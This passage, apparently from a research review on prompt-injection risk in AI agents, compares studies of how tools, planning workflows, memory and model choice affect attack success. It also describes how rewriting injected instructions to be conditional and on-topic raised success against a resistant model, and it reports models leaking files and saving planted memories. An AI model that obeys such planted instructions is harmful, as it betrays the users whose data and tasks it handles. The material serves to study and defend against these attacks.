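Researchers can test a risk factor more directly by changing one property of an agent and keeping the model and the attacks the same. Isbarov and colleagues did this by removing an agent's shell tools, and successful attacks fell from nine to five.

*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) compared two agent workflows. Four models each faced 500 attacks as a ReAct agent, which chooses each step after seeing the last result, and 500 as an agent that writes a plan first. The planning agent was generally harder to hijack. Planning reduced attack success by 20.0% for Gemini 3 Flash, but it did not help DeepSeek-V3. This supports Kim and colleagues' view that a flexible workflow adds risk, though apparently not for every model. Success rates also depend heavily on the setup. GPT-5 followed more than 90% of the attacks as a ReAct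 agent but never leaked the file in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

Some results follow directly from a study's design. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), removing the tool that saves memories reduced memory injection to 0 out of 40 attempts for each of six models. The paper acknowledges that this was inevitable, because an attack counted as successful only if the agent called that tool. The result therefore does not measure how much risk the tool adds when it is present.

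The same paper shows that testing with only one fixed attack can mislead researchers about which model is safer. When the planted text looked like a compliance memo, GPT-4o never saved it and GPT-5.1 saved it 47.5% of the time. When the text looked like a technical proposal, GPT-4o saved it every time and GPT-5.1 never did.

The choice of model can matter as much as the agent's design. *Bad Memory* (2026) tested attacks through the memory files of Claude and Codex agents, with ten trials for each of three goals. On average, attacks succeeded 63.4% of the time with Claude Haiku and 30% with the stronger Claude Opus. With Codex, attacks succeeded more often against the stronger model, at 60% for GPT-5.5 and 23.3% for GPT-5.2. The seven dimensions and the trifecta would give all four agents the same rating. MATRA could distinguish them, but only if the assessor knew how each model responded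 to this kind of attack.

Testing the rules for combining factors would take a larger experiment. For the trifecta, researchers could build eight versions of an agent, one for each combination of the three properties, and attack them all. If Willison is right, data theft should occur only in the version with all three. If the factors add up, as they do in AIVSS, each one should raise the risk by a similar amount whether or not the others are present.

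### What benchmarks hold constant

Existing benchmarks are poorly suited to such tests because they mostly compare models or defenses on a fixed set of agent tasks. For example, Dziemian and colleagues ran a competition that tested 13 models on the same scenarios, so its results can show which model resists injection best, but not whether an agent with fewer tools would have done better.

The attacks are also less varied than their number would lead a reader to expect. Chang and colleagues classified the attacks in nine benchmarks by nine binary properties. Most of the benchmarks concentrate on attacks that arrive in a single piece of visible, plainly worded text, take effect unconditionally and leave the agent's memory unchanged. LLMail-Inject has 208,095 attack texts but only four scenarios. AgentDojo does not specify whether the agent should trust the source of the planted text, although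 Meta's and Willison's rules depend on this.

The nine properties give 144 possible pairs of options, such as a hidden instruction that also changes the agent's memory. Nineteen of these pairs (13%) appeared in no benchmark. Among the less common options, 15 of 36 pairs (42%) were missing. This matters for risk models because amplification factors such as persistent memory apply mainly to the less common attacks.

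Chang and colleagues then rewrote 40 AgentDojo cases that GPT-5.6 Luna had resisted completely. In the new versions, the planted instruction applied only under a stated condition, was on the same topic as the user's task, and changed the content of an action without adding a new one. With no added defense, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 17.5%.

CaMeL, the system that separates planning from reading, allowed only 2.5% of attacks to succeed, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. A defense that used another model to remove planted instructions allowed 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of tasks. With 40 cases, these rates represent one and three successful attacks, so the difference could easily be chance. The experiment also changed three properties at once, so it can't show which of them made the attacks work.
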